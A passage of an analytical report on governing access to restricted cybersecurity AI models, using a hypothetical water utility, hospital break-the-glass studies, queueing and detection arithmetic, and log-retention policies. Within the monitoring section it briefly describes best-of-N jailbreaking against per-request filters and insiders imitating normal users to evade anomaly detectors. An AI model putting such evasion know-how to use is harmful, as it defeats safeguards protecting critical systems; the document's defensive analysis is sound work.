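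Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, goes further and argues that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", in which they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Rasmussen had already conceded part of this, noting that people practically never follow rules to the letter. That is why civil servants can strike by obeying every rule. He added that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a rule. Vaughan likewise accepts that the damage to the shuttles looked like a clear warning only in retrospect.

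The objection seriously weakens the claim that drift usually leads to disaster, because the three older accounts start from disasters and leave out workplaces that drifted for decades without one. It weakens much less the claim that practice moves away from written rules, since the anesthesia study observed this as it happened. With restricted models, drift can also do some damage without an accident. For example, a shared login makes the access records wrong from its first use, even if no one misuses it.

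To answer Dekker, an employer would have to study ordinary weeks as carefully as bad ones. It could pick a few uneventful projects at random and ask the people on them, without threatening anyone, how they really did the work.

### What shadow security reveals about a rule

If people often depart from procedure to make a bad rule workable, their departures also provide information about the rule. This is the main argument of Kirlappos and colleagues' work on shadow security, the precautions employees improvise. Thirty-seven of the 118 people interviewed wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used and took steps to protect the paper. Twelve kept working copies of files on their own laptops because the network connection was poor. One carried two company laptops because the locked one didn't let him install the software he needed.

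Shadow security is often a team's shared practice rather than one person's. Fifty-seven participants said they interpreted security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers decided who had access to data. But the three managers in the study had received no security training, and one based his team's rules on his own beliefs. Neighboring teams can therefore have different ideas of what is safe, each approved by a manager.

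The researchers recommend learning from these practices instead of trying to eliminate them. When people borrow logins because access takes so long to set up, for example, the company learns that it should fix the setup process first. Complaints are a less reliable way to find such problems. Eight participants felt that the concerns they had reported went unnoticed, and people who expect no answer stop reporting. The utility might receive no complaints about its restricted model's refusals for months and conclude that the filter was working well, even though half the team had moved to personal accounts.

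A violation shows that a rule is burdensome, but the rule may still be necessary. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, describes the traditional view that departures from procedure threaten safety. A rival view treats them as useful adaptations. Both can be true of the same act. An analyst who pastes code into an unapproved model has found a real fault in the filter, but she has also exposed the code. The sensible response is to ask what the rule protects and whether something less irritating would protect it equally well. Sometimes no alternative would, and then the rule should stay.

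### When the controls themselves drift

In the cases described so far, the rule stayed the same while people gradually stopped following it. Drift is harder to reverse when it changes who has access.

Permissions tend to accumulate because an administrator who removes access that someone still needs gets a complaint that afternoon, while nobody complains if she leaves access with someone who no longer needs it. Nineteen of the participants at the energy company worried about whether access was kept up to date. One knew of five or six people who still had a password after leaving the company or moving to another part of it.

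A small model shows how quickly the backlog grows. Suppose that in each quarter ten people at the utility finish a project and stop needing the restricted model, and that the administrator removes a share *r* of the idle accounts already on her list. If *U* is the number of idle accounts, then

*U*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *r*)*U* + 10

and the total settles at 10/*r*. If she removes 20% each quarter, there are about 30 idle accounts after a year and eventually 50. If she removes 80%, the figure stays at 12 or 13. The rates are invented, but the result doesn't depend on anyone granting access improperly. Every one of those 50 people had a good reason to be approved.

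Idle accounts attract thieves because the owner isn't there to notice a strange login. A colleague in a hurry can also borrow one without disrupting anyone's work. Anthropic's user caps force organizations in its higher tiers to remove some idle accounts, but nothing similar prompts organizations with Defense Access to do so.

Exceptions can become defaults in much the same way. Suppose the utility requires a named manager to authorize each test, and the manager goes on leave. The administrator lets one group of contractors start with the manager's name left blank. When the next group arrives, she saves time by copying the previous group's settings, including the blank field. A year later, nobody remembers that the field was compulsory. Emergency access that people use every week is another exception that has become a default.

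Reviewers can drift too, so reviews may miss these changes. NASA held a formal review before every launch, open to all and deliberately adversarial. According to Vaughan, it ratified the flights with damaged parts because senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information. After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, rewrote procedures and set up a new safety office. But the safety staff at each center were still funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee, and budget pressure from outside the agency undid some of the other reforms. Vaughan attributes the loss of Columbia, 17 years after Challenger, to largely the same organizational causes.

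Access programs have a similar weakness. The administrator who reviews a team's access usually works for the same employer and relies on the team to say who still needs it. The developer in turn relies on the customer. After several reviews in which the team said everyone still needed access, the administrator may stop asking and approve the list.

Her choice of baseline for the list also matters. Suppose a team with Defense Access grows by a fifth each quarter, from 25 users to 52 in a year. If she checks each list against the previous one, she never sees more than nine new names, each probably with a plausible reason to be there. Checking it against the original application would show her that the team has doubled, and somebody would have to explain why.

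## Faster approval, temporary access and emergency exceptions

Comparing her list with the original application lets the administrator remove people who no longer need the model, but it doesn't help people who need it and aren't on the list, such as the programmer who borrowed the analyst's login because he couldn't get his own access until the next day. Borrowing took about two minutes. The official route can be slower than that, since most people would rather follow the rule and avoid any risk of blame. But it has to be fast enough that waiting seems reasonable, and a day is too long for a repair due the same night.

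### Watching the work, then testing the rule

An employer first needs to know who does which task, and when. Norwegian hospitals have faced this problem with patient records. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), drew on access logs, workshops, observation and interviews, and concluded that access should follow the process of caring for a patient.

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to electronic records, reproduces an example from Norway's standard for such records. A surgeon orders a check-up for a year after an operation and notes what information it will require. A year later, another doctor opens the patient's record by selecting that check-up. He doesn't have to ask for permission, because the surgeon's decision already gives him access. The water utility could similarly give the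 programmer temporary access when a manager assigns him the repair.

Observation takes time, though, and the software may not fit what observers find. Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway introduced this kind of access in 2012. The software could not match every group's way of working, and staff complained that they had to use exceptions too often, so the hospital gave them wider access than it had originally wanted.

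Access can also be too narrow and too wide at once. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 26.5% of 395 health workers said missing access had kept them from doing a task. In another, about 52% of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital agreed at least partly that they could see records of patients they had no responsibility for. An employer that relies only on complaints will learn about missing access but not about excessive access.

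The next step is to let a few users try the draft rule on real tasks before it takes effect. Hystad notes that health workers had no part in designing most published access models for health care. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs, while too much invites breaches. A test can show which problem a rule is closer to causing. The utility could ask five people to get a colleague approved at seven in the evening, time them, and ask what they would have done on a normal day with nobody watching.

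Testing a new rule delays it by perhaps two weeks, during which the old rule stays in force. Testers will also ask for conveniences that the employer can't safely provide. The employer should tell them in advance which parts of the rule can change, or they will feel ignored when it refuses their requests.

### An ordinary tool for ordinary tasks

The employer can shorten the queue for the restricted model by removing people who don't need it. Anthropic says its generally available models can review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. If the programmer only wants to know why his repair breaks the monthly invoices, a generally available model is enough.

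The drawback is that people then have to choose between two tools. Some will start in the ordinary one, get blocked halfway through and have to move their work to the other. Others will paste details of an unrepaired flaw into the ordinary tool because it was already open. The employer can reduce the second risk by approving the ordinary tool for the same source code, so that someone who picks the wrong one loses a few minutes but doesn't expose anything.

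### How long approval takes

Approval has two stages, and people easily confuse them. The developer vets an organization once, and the organization's administrator then lets in individual colleagues. Anthropic publishes targets for its own stage:

| Application | Target for a decision | What the applicant can use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days | Generally available models |
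| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but reviews now take longer because of high demand | Defense Access, if the applicant qualifies |
| Specialized Access | None; reviews take longer than for Red Team Access | A lower tier, if the applicant qualifies |

Applicants may still have to wait after approval, because on most products an administrator has to switch the access on. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider get the Mythos models about five business days after approval, so if the decision takes two days, they can wait more than a week in total. Applicants can't edit a submitted application, and if Anthropic rejects it because a document is missing, they must wait seven days before reapplying.

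Longer reviews can be justified, because a mistaken approval for Specialized Access could help somebody attack a power grid. But a testing firm already under contract with a client won't stop work for an unknown number of weeks, and its staff may know somebody at another firm whose access they could use.

Granting a lower tier during the review should reduce this pressure. Suppose a tester waits 15 working days and has two tasks a day that need the model. Suppose also that each blocked task has a 2% chance of leading to a workaround. With no access, all 30 tasks are blocked, and the chance of at least one workaround is about 45%. If Defense Access covers 70% of the tasks, nine remain blocked and the chance falls to about 17%. If the tester instead had no access but waited only two days, four tasks would be blocked and the chance would be about 8%.

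Those rates are invented, and nobody has measured how interim access affects violations. In some cases it could increase the temptation to break the rules. A tester with Defense Access can confirm that a flaw exists but then get stuck when he needs an exploit to show the client how serious it is. Asking a friend with Red Team Access for help seems most reasonable at that point, because he is one step from finishing. Still, he would get stuck like this much more often if he had no access.

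The second stage matters more to the programmer, because the utility already has its approval. Adding him probably takes the administrator a few minutes once she reads his message. The delay comes from her other work. If requests arrive at random and the time she needs for each one also varies at random, queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision as

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of requests she could decide in a day and *λ* is the number that arrive. If she can decide ten a day and nine arrive, the average is a full working day, even though she spends less than an hour on each. At five a day, it would be about an hour and a half. Queues grow very quickly as an office nears its capacity, which may be part of the reason why high demand has pushed Anthropic's Red Team reviews past their target.

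The utility could therefore approve the most common requests automatically. Suppose 60% of requests come from employees who have been assigned a repair and want to work only on the utility's own systems. If software approves those immediately, most people don't wait at all, and only 3.6 requests a day reach the administrator. These are probably harder, so suppose she can now decide only six a day. The average wait for her decision still falls from eight hours to a little over three.

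With automatic approval, however, nobody is there to notice when something is odd, and people will learn which answers pass. The utility can limit the damage by automatically approving only lowest-tier requests and taking the facts from its own records. If the software can look up the ticket, the programmer doesn't have to claim to have a repair to do.

### Access that ends by itself

Quick approval would fill the list of approved users with people who needed the model once. To prevent this, each approval can have an end date on which software removes the access.

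In the earlier example, ten people a quarter finished with the model, and an administrator who removed 20% of idle accounts each quarter eventually had 50 of them. With end dates, an account stays idle only until its current period runs out, which on average is half a period after its owner finishes. The following table assumes the same ten people a quarter, 100 active users, and two minutes to renew:

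| Length of each grant | Idle accounts on an average day | Renewals a year | Time spent on renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.4 | About 5,200 | 174 hours |
| 30 days | 1.7 | About 1,200 | 41 hours |
| 90 days | 5 | About 400 | 14 hours |

Even the 90-day limit reduces the number of idle accounts by nine-tenths. Shortening the limit from 30 days to seven removes only about one more idle account and requires 4,000 extra renewals. A 30-day limit looks sensible for ordinary defensive work. For exploit development, where one idle account could do far more harm, a seven-day limit may be worth the extra renewals.

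The table assumes that people who have finished their work don't renew. Some will, because clicking a button is easier than working out whether they'll need the model next month. The software could require an open ticket for each renewal, which people with no current work wouldn't have. This would also block people who are between projects, but they can get access back quickly when the next one starts.

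Automatic removal of access can lead to violations when it happens at a bad time. If an analyst's access ends at midnight on Friday in the middle of an incident, the analyst may borrow someone else's login. It would help to warn users three days earlier, set end dates on weekday mornings, and let administrators restore recent access without repeating the approval. Removal should also cover people who change jobs within the company, since their accounts otherwise look normal. But if the personnel records are wrong, the software will lock out someone who still does the work.

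### Emergency access

Even with a good approval process, someone will eventually need access that the rules didn't anticipate, at a time when nobody can approve it. Emergency access, also called "break-the-glass" access, lets users approve their own requests immediately by giving a reason, and someone reviews the decision later.

The idea goes back at least to 1999, when the Australian computer scientist Dean Povey proposed what he called optimistic security. Zurko's *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)* describes his talk that September. Povey asked the audience to imagine a hospital on a stormy night, with the only bridge to it down. The night staff need information they can't normally see, and a patient dies because a traditional system denies the staff access.

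Povey's companion paper, *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999), sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the system allows, dangerous ones, which it forbids, and questionable ones in between. His example of a questionable action involves an employee who comes in early to print an urgent proposal and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. The employee normally shouldn't touch those settings, but he has a good reason to do so this time because the administrator is away.

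Povey proposed allowing questionable actions, which traditional systems treat as dangerous. The system would record them, and the administrator could reverse them afterward if the user's reason turned out to be bad. He thought this would work if users were generally trustworthy, rarely needed such actions, and did nothing the administrator couldn't repair. His prototype for the Solaris operating system asked users for their password, logged what they did, and saved enough information to restore any files they changed.

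Povey also found a gap in this approach. If a user opens a protected file to everyone for five minutes, the software can restore the protection, but the administrator can't be sure what the user did in the meantime. Povey also had no clear way to undo messages sent over a network.

Hospitals adopted similar arrangements. The American Medical Association's guidance note *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary* (2025) describes the usual American version for electronic health records (EHRs). A user opening a specially protected record enters extra login information and a specific reason. Designated security or compliance staff then monitor each access. In Norway, according to Hystad, common precautions include a time limit and showing only part of the record, so that the user has to repeat the procedure to see more. Under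 national guidance, Norwegian hospitals should follow up each emergency use as a deviation from normal practice.

### When exceptions are the normal route

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to be considered exceptions. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons were uninformative or came from a ready-made list, that auditing it for misuse was infeasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty more generally. When health workers can approve their own access to a wide range of records, they generate so much data that it is hard to work out by hand which uses were legitimate.

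Staff also use exceptions outside emergencies. Norwegian systems typically have one kind of exception for true emergencies and a more general kind for legitimate work that the writers of the access rules didn't foresee. Hystad reports Rostad's later count for eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all the times they opened a record, and the emergency exception 67 times.

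That is about 800 routine exceptions for each emergency. Use of the emergency route seems to have stayed rare because the general one was available and, presumably, easier. If an employer offers only one override, people will probably use it for both purposes, and the few real emergencies will be hard to find in the log.

Hystad also describes a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where a third of the heaviest users of the general exception did not choose their reason deliberately. When researchers there interviewed 17 heavy users, about half found the procedure irritating and the rest said that one gets used to it, and neither answer suggests that it still made them stop and think.

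The logs were still useful where staff gave informative reasons, because Rostad and Edsberg could see which legitimate tasks the access rules had left out and suggest how to allow them without an exception. If 40 engineers at the utility give "covering for a colleague on leave" as their reason, the utility should add a normal procedure for it.

Some American health systems put the records of all their employees, and of the employees' close relatives, behind the break-the-glass procedure to stop coworkers from snooping. The AMA points out that the federal privacy rule doesn't require this, and it recommends protecting only the records of people who ask, mainly because the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. According to *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025), an article from the AMA's news service, the association still considers the procedure useful when people outside the health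 system need a record, for example in another hospital's emergency department. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in reducing their paperwork, but Rostad and Edsberg's logs also support its recommendation, since the reasons people give become less useful to an auditor the more often they have to give them.

### How many exceptions a reviewer can read

Later review is what separates emergency access from open access, so somebody has to have time to do it. If people open records *N* times a day, a share *e* of these are exceptions, and each takes *m* minutes to review, the work in hours is

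*N* × *e* × *m* / 60

For 20,000 accesses a day and five minutes per review:

| Share that are exceptions | Exceptions a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (as in the eight Norwegian hospitals) | 3,400 | 283 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 1% | 200 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.7 |

The employer needs 11 or 12 full-time reviewers at 5%, but at 0.1% one person can finish the work in a morning. In a master's thesis that simulated a large Norwegian hospital, Magnussen and Stavik similarly found that auditing every exception was unfeasible and that checking even a few percent was a very large job.

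Employers could shorten each review, but a reviewer who has to read a reason every two minutes will probably start approving exceptions without much thought. Software can do some of the work. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a system by Fabbri and LeFevre that automatically explained more than 94% of accesses to patient records. If it did equally well on exceptions, the 83 hours of review would fall to five. It would probably do worse, since an exception is by definition a case the ordinary rules weren't written for.

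Other software looks for suspicious patterns. In a trial at Oslo University Hospital that Hystad describes, a program scored about 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 an especially high score. Clinic managers followed up 29, which is a manageable number, but nobody knows how much snooping was among the millions that the program scored lower.

Reviewing emergency access to restricted models would be a different workload. A red team of 75 might need only five exceptions a week, but each would take much longer to review. A reviewer can check in five minutes whether a nurse was treating a patient, but not read six hours of work by an AI agent. If each review took half a day, five exceptions would occupy one person for half the week. An employer could staff that, so any argument against emergency access to these models needs a reason other than workload.

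### Should a restricted model have an emergency override?

Povey's conditions are a good test for an access program. Its users are mostly trustworthy, since the developer or their employer has vetted them, and their emergencies should be rare if the normal route is fast. But the third condition, that an administrator can repair the result, often fails. If somebody uses an override to produce a working exploit and sends it to the wrong person, a reviewer who reads the log the next morning can't get it back. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) makes the same criticism of hospital audits, which take place after the damage may already have happened.

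Hospitals accept that risk because refusing access can kill a patient. Hystad reports that Rostad contrasts them with most other safety-critical systems, where the rule is to deny access when in doubt. Povey himself thought strict controls suited financial systems better because of the danger of fraud. Restricted models seem more like financial systems than hospital systems. A thief with a stolen login would also try an override first, and could easily type "urgent incident" as the reason.

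The best argument for an override is that delay also does damage. Povey complained that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access, and a utility with an intruder in its network can't wait until Monday for approval. Suppose each use of an override prevents 50 hours of damage on average, and one use in 5,000 leaks an exploit. The override then does more good than harm unless a leak causes more than 250,000 hours of damage. If 300 utilities run the vulnerable software, that is about 830 hours per utility, or a month's work for five people. A serious attack could easily do more damage than that, but a leaked malware analysis would do far less, so the same calculation favors an override for malware analysis.

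These figures are made up, and the real ones are unknown. Because a leaked exploit could cost so much more than the average delay, users should not be able to approve themselves for exploit development or attacks on live systems. Smaller exceptions are easier to defend:

| Situation | Who approves | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user's access runs out during an incident | The user, by giving a reason | One extension of 24 hours |
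| An approved user needs another team's earlier reports | The user, by giving a reason | Reports about the affected system only |
| A colleague needs the model for defensive work on the utility's own systems | An administrator on call | Lowest tier, until the next morning |
| A user wants a higher tier, or access for an outsider | Nobody at the utility | The normal application |

In the first case, the user is already approved, so the extension adds only time. The second case gives access to existing reports, not the model. Its limit follows *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), which proposes that an emergency override for health records should release only the smallest set relevant to the emergency. The reports could still leak, so the team should leave working exploits out of the folder.

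In the third case, the programmer needs only an administrator who answers the phone, not an emergency override. Anthropic's instructions for the program don't describe an emergency route, but at the Defense level an administrator can add him. Paying an administrator to be on call is probably the cheapest way for the utility to prevent borrowed logins in the evening.

For anything more dangerous, *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) proposes emergency accounts that can only request temporary access. Several people must approve each request, and any use of the account immediately alerts the security team. This avoids keeping a powerful account that a thief could use at any time, but it is slower than an override. The approvers may also grant requests as favors to one another, so at least one should come from outside the team that wants the access.

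The utility can prepare for some emergencies by having standby staff approved in advance. For Red Team Access, it would have to name them in the application, and it could then leave their access off until an incident begins. The list would be longer than daily work requires, and somebody would have to keep it up to date, but during an attack the administrator could turn on access for a colleague whom the utility had already checked.

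## Monitoring authorized users and handling reports

When a water utility gives an employee access to an AI system during an attack, someone will want to know afterward how he used it. The obvious place to look is the usage log, which records the account and time of each request and the number of requests. It may also include the prompts and the model's answers. A reviewer could learn from the log that one account made 400 requests about the billing server between midnight and 4 a.m.

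The log doesn't show who used the account, why they wanted the answers, or where the answers went after they were copied. Other records can fill some of these gaps. Door records may show that the account's owner had left the building by eight, and a repair ticket may explain why someone was testing the server at midnight. But the employer holds those records. The developer can compare requests from all its customers but knows little about the circumstances of any of them. Hospital logs have a similar weakness. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection*, a 2020 review by Rule and colleagues found that many studies of these logs lacked the context needed to interpret an access.

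Request volume is particularly easy to misread, because an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to tidy up one harmless script and a thief may need only one answer.

### Thirty days of prompts and answers

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which include every version of Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.

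Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. A filter that checks each request separately might block 299 of them and pass the last without connecting them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse has involved customers' stolen credentials, which are also hard for the company to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. A second person on an account looks much the same whether he stole the password or borrowed it, so a system that detects stolen passwords will also flag some that were shared as a favor.

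By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Some violations last longer than the thirty days for which Anthropic normally keeps prompts. The man at the energy company borrowed colleagues' logins for about four months. If an investigator discovered similar borrowing after four months, Anthropic would have only the last month of prompts. An employer that wants a longer record has to keep its own and protect the growing collection of exploits it contains.

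Many customers found even 30 days of data retention unacceptable. Law firms and banks have rules that limit who may see privileged documents or market-sensitive information. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that firms in regulated industries could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. A firm that avoids the models for this reason may still have its data retained if a lawyer there gives up waiting and uses a personal account, because retention was already standard on Anthropic's consumer plans.

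Anthropic has since let eligible customers use the Fable models for internal work without having their conversations retained, a temporary measure that it can withdraw. For internal work in the Cyber Verification Program, the exemption also covers Mythos. Filters still check requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for patterns later. It may therefore have the least evidence about some of the riskiest work it permits.

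Both companies are trying to resolve the conflict by separating the search for patterns from the reading of content. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that automatically compares related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of a flagged activity but can't read the conversation. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches them and sends any flags to the customer's reviewers. Large banks helped with the design. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the head of a group that includes the banks' security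 chiefs says the design had to settle who holds the data and keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

These designs leave the decision to people who can ask the analyst what happened and look up her repair ticket, which should make a harmless violation much easier to recognize. However, the reviewers may be her friends, and their company could lose its access if the developer hears about the breach.

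### How harmless violations hide harmful ones

A detector that flags unusual behavior will flag favors and shortcuts along with attacks, and somebody has to sort them. Suppose an organization's users run *N* sessions, of which *M* are malicious and *H* are harmless violations. The detector catches 90% of both and wrongly flags a share *f* of the remaining sessions. The malicious share of all alerts is then

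0.9*M* / (0.9*M* + 0.9*H* + *f*(*N* − *M* − *H*))

With 100,000 sessions and 10 malicious ones, the results are as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Harmless violations | Ordinary sessions wrongly flagged | Alerts | Malicious share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,008 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 199 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2,889 | 0.31% |
| 100 | 2% | 2,097 | 0.43% |

Each row contains the same nine detected attacks. If the security team has time to read 200 alerts, chosen at random, it will find about two of the nine in the first case and all of them in the second. The company has achieved this without improving the detector. It might, for example, have approved an ordinary model for personal tasks or paid an administrator to be on call in the evening.

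Reviewers are also more likely to stay attentive when there are fewer harmless violations. In the first case, a reviewer who reads 50 alerts has about a 63% chance of finding nothing malicious and will soon expect the next alert to be harmless too. With only 100 harmless violations, that chance falls to about 7%.

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, ordinary sessions produce about 2,000 alerts, so removing 810 that came from harmless violations makes little difference. With or without those 810, someone who read 200 alerts would find less than one attack on average. A company with such a detector should lower its false-alarm rate first, because reducing harmless violations helps most when they, rather than the detector's mistakes, produce most of the alerts.

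The 90% figure for malicious sessions is probably too high. A careful insider knows the company is watching and will try to look like other users, as the group that used Mythos Preview to build simple websites reportedly did. If the detector catches only three of the ten attacks, the other seven never enter the queue, and reducing harmless violations won't change that.

### Looking for a legitimate reason

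A reviewer can also start by setting aside the logged accesses that have an obvious legitimate reason. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, did this with patient records at the University of Michigan Health System. They observed that the reason for an access is usually recorded elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Dr. Dave opens Alice's record and the appointments table shows that she had an appointment with him, the access needs no further explanation.

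Formally, an explanation is a path through the database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. A nurse's path might run from Alice to her appointment, then to Dr. Dave, and then to the nurse who works with him. Alice's appointment with some other doctor would not explain Dr. Dave's access, because that path never reaches him. The program searched six days of data for types of path that occurred often and found 277, few enough for an administrator to check by hand.

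The database didn't record who worked with whom, so the program inferred teams from which employees opened the same records. One team combined psychiatric staff with medical students who were apparently training there that week, a connection that a department list wouldn't have shown.

The log covered one week and about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees. Most of the 94% that the method explained were repeats, which it counted as explained because the same person had opened the same record before. So if a snooper opened a neighbor's record twice, the second access would count as explained. First accesses are a harder test, and appointments, visits and documents alone explained only 11% of them. With more data and the inferred teams, the figure rose to 73%.

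As the program explained more accesses, it also produced more wrong explanations. The researchers mixed in an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees with patients at random. At one setting, after they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, about a third of the accesses the program explained were fake. Real snoopers don't choose patients at random, so the method might do better or worse against them.

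Fabbri (2017) later wrote in *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* that a commercial version could filter out 95% to 99% of accesses. This figure comes from the founder of the company that sells it. Even at 99%, a hospital like Michigan's would have about 45,000 accesses left to examine each week.

AI sessions would be easier to review in one respect, because there are far fewer of them. If the utility runs 1,000 sessions a week and software explains 94% of them, a reviewer has 60 left to read. To explain a session, the utility would link it to a repair ticket. For example, the session on the analyst's account was about the billing server, and she has an open ticket for that server. Fabbri and LeFevre point out that typing a reason for every access is a large burden on users, and this method avoids it.

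But the patient is recorded in every entry of a hospital log, while a prompt may not mention any system. Software would have to work out the target from the code, the files or the commands an agent ran. Exploratory research may have no ticket. In Michigan, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included a nursing service that helps with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. A security team that helps everyone would probably have the same problem. The check should also apply to each system an agent touches, not only the one where it started.

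The choice of acceptable paths affects whether reviewers notice lent logins. When the programmer uses the analyst's account, the ticket is in his name and the account is in hers, so the session has no direct explanation and a reviewer will probably notice it. If the utility also accepts a ticket held by a colleague on the same project as an explanation, fewer sessions will be unexplained, but reviewers will be less likely to notice the loan. The utility could keep the stricter rule for exploit development and use the looser one for sorting security alerts.

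Nobody appears to have tested the method on a restricted model. It seems worth trying, but the employer would have to run it because only the employer has the tickets. An insider can also open a false ticket or harm a system that a real ticket covers.

### The effects of being watched

Monitoring may cause some of the rule-breaking it is meant to detect. In Posey and Shoss's diary study, people broke rules more often when they worried that compliance would make them feel watched. Chase Thiel and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment that gave 200 American employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat (*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, 2022). Those who believed they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. The researchers think that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and that fair treatment weakens the effect.

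Cheating on an experimental task is quite different from lending a login to a colleague with a deadline, so the experiment is only loosely relevant. The evidence on stress is broader. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples from research on electronic monitoring at work and found that monitoring raised stress, but found no evidence that it improved performance. Employees had better attitudes where monitoring was open and less invasive.

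However, the meta-analysis of security compliance found that people who expected their employer to detect a violation were more likely to follow the rules. Both results can be true, because employees may obey the rules they think the company checks while resenting the checking enough to care less about the other rules. They may also move their work somewhere unmonitored, as the analyst did when she opened a personal account.

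The best reply to the objection is that some uses are too dangerous to go unmonitored, whatever the effect on morale. If a team can use the system to produce a working attack on a power grid, a developer that keeps no records could not tell whether someone with a stolen account had done the same. The team's members have also agreed to monitoring as a condition of access. This reply is strong for exploit development but rather weak for an analyst who sorts security alerts.

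An employer can therefore monitor dangerous work closely and ordinary work lightly. It should tell users what it records, who can read the records and what triggers a review. It should also promise that managers won't use the logs to compare employees' output, though that promise is harder to keep. Once the logs exist, some manager will want to know why one analyst makes half as many requests as another, and after that, staff will reasonably regard the whole system as supervision of their work.

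### After somebody discovers a violation

On Tuesday morning, an alert about an unfamiliar device leads the utility to the programmer who used the analyst's login. To contain the damage, the administrator immediately resets the password, closes open sessions and cancels any keys. Somebody also has to ask where the outputs went and whether the programmer gave the password to anyone else. If the investigation may need the developer's records, the utility should ask for them before the 30 days run out.

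Logs are incomplete, so investigators also need to ask the analyst whom she told and the programmer what he copied. If both expect to lose their jobs, they will say as little as possible, at a time when the access may still be open. Leniency is therefore partly a way to get this information quickly.

Next, the utility should find out what kept the analyst from using the official route by asking what she tried before she lent the login. If she messaged the administrator at six and got no reply, that was the obstacle. If she never considered asking, the team's habits may matter more than the waiting time, and a faster process alone won't change those habits.

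It makes sense to decide what should happen to her only after that. Many hospitals and airlines use an approach called just culture, which responds differently to an honest mistake, a risk that someone wrongly thought was justified, and reckless behavior. Intent is hard to judge, but investigators can check whether the person asked for permission first, limited what she shared, told anyone afterward, or tried to hide it.

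The grade should also depend on the risk that the person took, not on how things turned out. Two analysts who lend the same access for the same reason have made the same decision, even if only one borrower leaks an exploit. The utility might use a scale like this:

| What happened | What matters most | Response to the person | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| She used the restricted model to plan a holiday | Low risk, no concealment | A reminder | Make an ordinary model as easy to open |
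| She lent her login for an urgent repair and reported it the next morning | She tried the official route first | No penalty | Put an administrator on call |
| She lent it again after the utility had put an administrator on call | She had a quick alternative | A formal warning, perhaps a temporary loss of access | Ask why she didn't call |
| She pasted a working exploit into an unapproved tool to save time | High risk, though no wish to cause harm | Suspension of access during the investigation | Approve a second model for blocked work |
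| She lent her login for money and deleted the messages | Concealment and private gain | Referral to investigators | Search for similar cases |

James Reason, the psychologist who distinguished errors from violations, recommended a further check called the substitution test. Investigators ask whether a comparable colleague in the same situation would probably have done the same. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. On a team where everyone shares logins, investigators using this test would excuse every member. The violation is then mainly the manager's responsibility, and the utility should deal with the whole team at once.

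The last step, changing the rule or the system, is the easiest to skip because the urgent problem is over by then. If the utility warns the analyst but leaves evening approvals unchanged, the next programmer with a repair due that night will face the same choice, and will know that people who get caught receive a warning. A company could refuse to close a case until someone has either changed the process or written down why it should stay the same.

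### Reports without punishment

The utility found this loan through an alert, but most borrowed logins probably trigger nothing, so the company depends on people who report themselves or tell someone about a colleague. A simple calculation shows when that is likely. If reporting costs the employee *R*, a discovered cover-up costs *H*, and *q* is the chance of discovery, she has a selfish reason to report only if

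*R* < *qH*

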